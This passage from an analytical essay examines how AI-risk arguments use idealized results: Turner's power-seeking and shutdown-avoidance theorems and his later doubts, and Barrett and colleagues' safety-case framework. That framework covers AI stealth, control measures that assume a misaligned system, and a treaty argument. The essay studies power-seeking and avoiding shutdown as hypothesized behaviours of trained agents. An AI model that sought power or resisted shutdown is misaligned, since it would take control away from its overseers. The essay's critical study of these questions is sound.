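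Turner later withdrew much of this. After arguing in 2022 that trained systems do not pursue reward, he added disclaimers to the paper. By 2024 he no longer endorsed his online explanation, saying its mathematics was correct but its speculation seemed wrong. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he regretted spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He worried that people in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound arguments.

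To explain what is wrong with counting the functions that fit the training examples, Turner quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on neural networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. Each problem has about 20,000 possible answers, so if training picked at random among all the functions that fit, the network would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. Trained networks do much better, so counting is a poor way to predict what training will produce.

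Turner's change of mind does not alter what he and his co-authors proved. He also excluded systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents from his 2024 argument. When a commenter asked about training powerful systems for a very long time on outcomes in rich environments, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea. Companies now train agents on large numbers of scored tasks, which is closer to the case he excluded.

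Defenders of the paper can say that Turner and colleagues stated their caveats and that readers overreached, and the record partly supports this defense. The caveats were in the introduction and the conclusion, where people look. The next year, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and reported the results, a test that few users of a chameleon model would choose to run.

But DeAngelo and Stulz also printed their caveats, and Pfleiderer did not think this was enough, because people repeat titles and leave out introductions. Readers overreached, and so did Turner, in the interview and in his online explanation. The charge therefore fits some of Turner's uses of the paper better than it fits the paper itself.

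### A falsehood that is true enough

An idealization matters more when someone relies on it to make a decision. Developers often justify building or using an advanced AI system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI tools can now produce coherent safety cases that nobody really understands. They therefore want the people responsible to identify every idealization in the argument and judge whether it is good enough for the decision.

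Barrett and colleagues take their standard for idealizations from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that some real regularities show up only under idealizing assumptions, because too much information hides them. They call such an idealization a felicitous falsehood, a deliberate inaccuracy that improves understanding and is true enough for the decision. They distinguish it from a useful assumption, which people accept so that they can reason at all, whether or not it is true. An idealization that is neither may provide a defeater, a reason to think the argument could be wrong.

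Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robot company that wants an AI system to write its software. The company's safety case borrowed from one that Google DeepMind had published, which assumed, among other things, that an AI system's ability to act stealthily can be judged by comparison with a human's. They tested four idealizations from it and accepted none. Three had too little evidence and became defeaters, and a later version of the company's case had replaced the fourth.

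They then turned to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international treaty against building superintelligence. This time all four idealizations passed, though one had a possible defeater. The statement that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, "should be modelled as having the goal of power-seeking" passed without reservation.

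Barrett and colleagues support this verdict in two sentences. They say that theoretical and empirical evidence shows the statement is true enough, and that rewarding systems for completing goals leads them to learn power-seeking as a means. Elsewhere they list evidence for the book's argument as a whole, including Bostrom's and Steve Omohundro's arguments for instrumental convergence and the CoinRun experiments. But the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, which is a wrong goal but not a power-seeking one. In the robot company's case, they raise a defeater against an assumption because it lacks evidence. They offer this part of their work only as a sketch, but they say that idealizations need stronger justification as the stakes rise, and here the stakes include human extinction.

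Whether the verdict is right depends on which purpose the idealization serves. By their definition, a felicitous falsehood exposes an important structure or mechanism, which is close to a minimalist purpose. Defenders of the idealization would then have to show that power-seeking appears when the supposed core factor, reward for completing goals, is present and disappears when it is absent. But the sentence about rewards is meant to be literally true, so it describes a cause without showing that a falsehood helps anyone see it.

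Another possible purpose is caution. In the robot company's case, Barrett and colleagues assume that the AI system is misaligned and look for controls that would work anyway. This is sensible because controls that can stop a hostile system will also stop a harmless one, so the company loses only the expense of unnecessary controls. A treaty is different because either mistake could do serious harm. Barrett and colleagues say that a country that wrongly carries on risks extinction, while one that wrongly stops may lose economic, scientific and medical benefits and fall behind countries that don't sign. Its government needs to know how likely power-seeking is, and assuming the worst would hide that likelihood.

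Suppose the treaty argument depends on power-seeking and several other claims, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the other claims are all true. If power-seeking has a 30 per cent chance of being true given the others, the argument has a 15 per cent chance of being right. If the government treats power-seeking as true enough and stops asking about it, it will raise its estimate to 50 per cent without any new evidence.

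Calling the statement "true enough for the decision" therefore requires a forecast about the systems that companies will train. Barrett and colleagues don't support that forecast with an estimate of how often, and how strongly, such systems seek power. The label also makes the claim harder to challenge. If someone objects that many trained systems do not seek power, a defender can reply that the statement is admittedly false, even though the treaty argument relies on it as if it were true. Barrett and colleagues do offer a safeguard by asking decision-makers to show that they can "spot felicitous falsehoods doing too much work".

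### How to cite an idealized result

Anyone who cites an idealized result can guard against this mistake in three steps:

1. State the purpose that the result serves in the new argument, which may differ from the purpose its authors had.
2. Name the test that this purpose requires, such as a removal path for a Galilean idealization.
3. Say whether anyone has run the test and what happened. If nobody has, make only the weaker claim that existing tests support.

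Turner and colleagues write in their introduction that they are "grounding the claim that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power". A policy adviser who repeated this sentence and cited the theorems for it would be making a claim about real agents, with optimal policies standing in for them, so the purpose would be Galilean. The test is whether the result still holds when more realistic agents replace the optimal ones.

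Researchers have run part of this test. The tendency to seek power still appeared when Turner and Tadepalli allowed imperfect choices and when Krakovna and Kramar counted only goals that fit an agent's training. But the result still depends on giving every goal equal weight, and nobody has repeated the count with the goals that training actually produces.

The adviser could then write: "Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and could settle in states other than shutdown, avoiding shutdown is its best choice under at least half of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards. Later work showed that the result does not require the agent to choose perfectly. Whether trained systems will avoid shutdown depends on which goals they learn, which the theorems do not determine."
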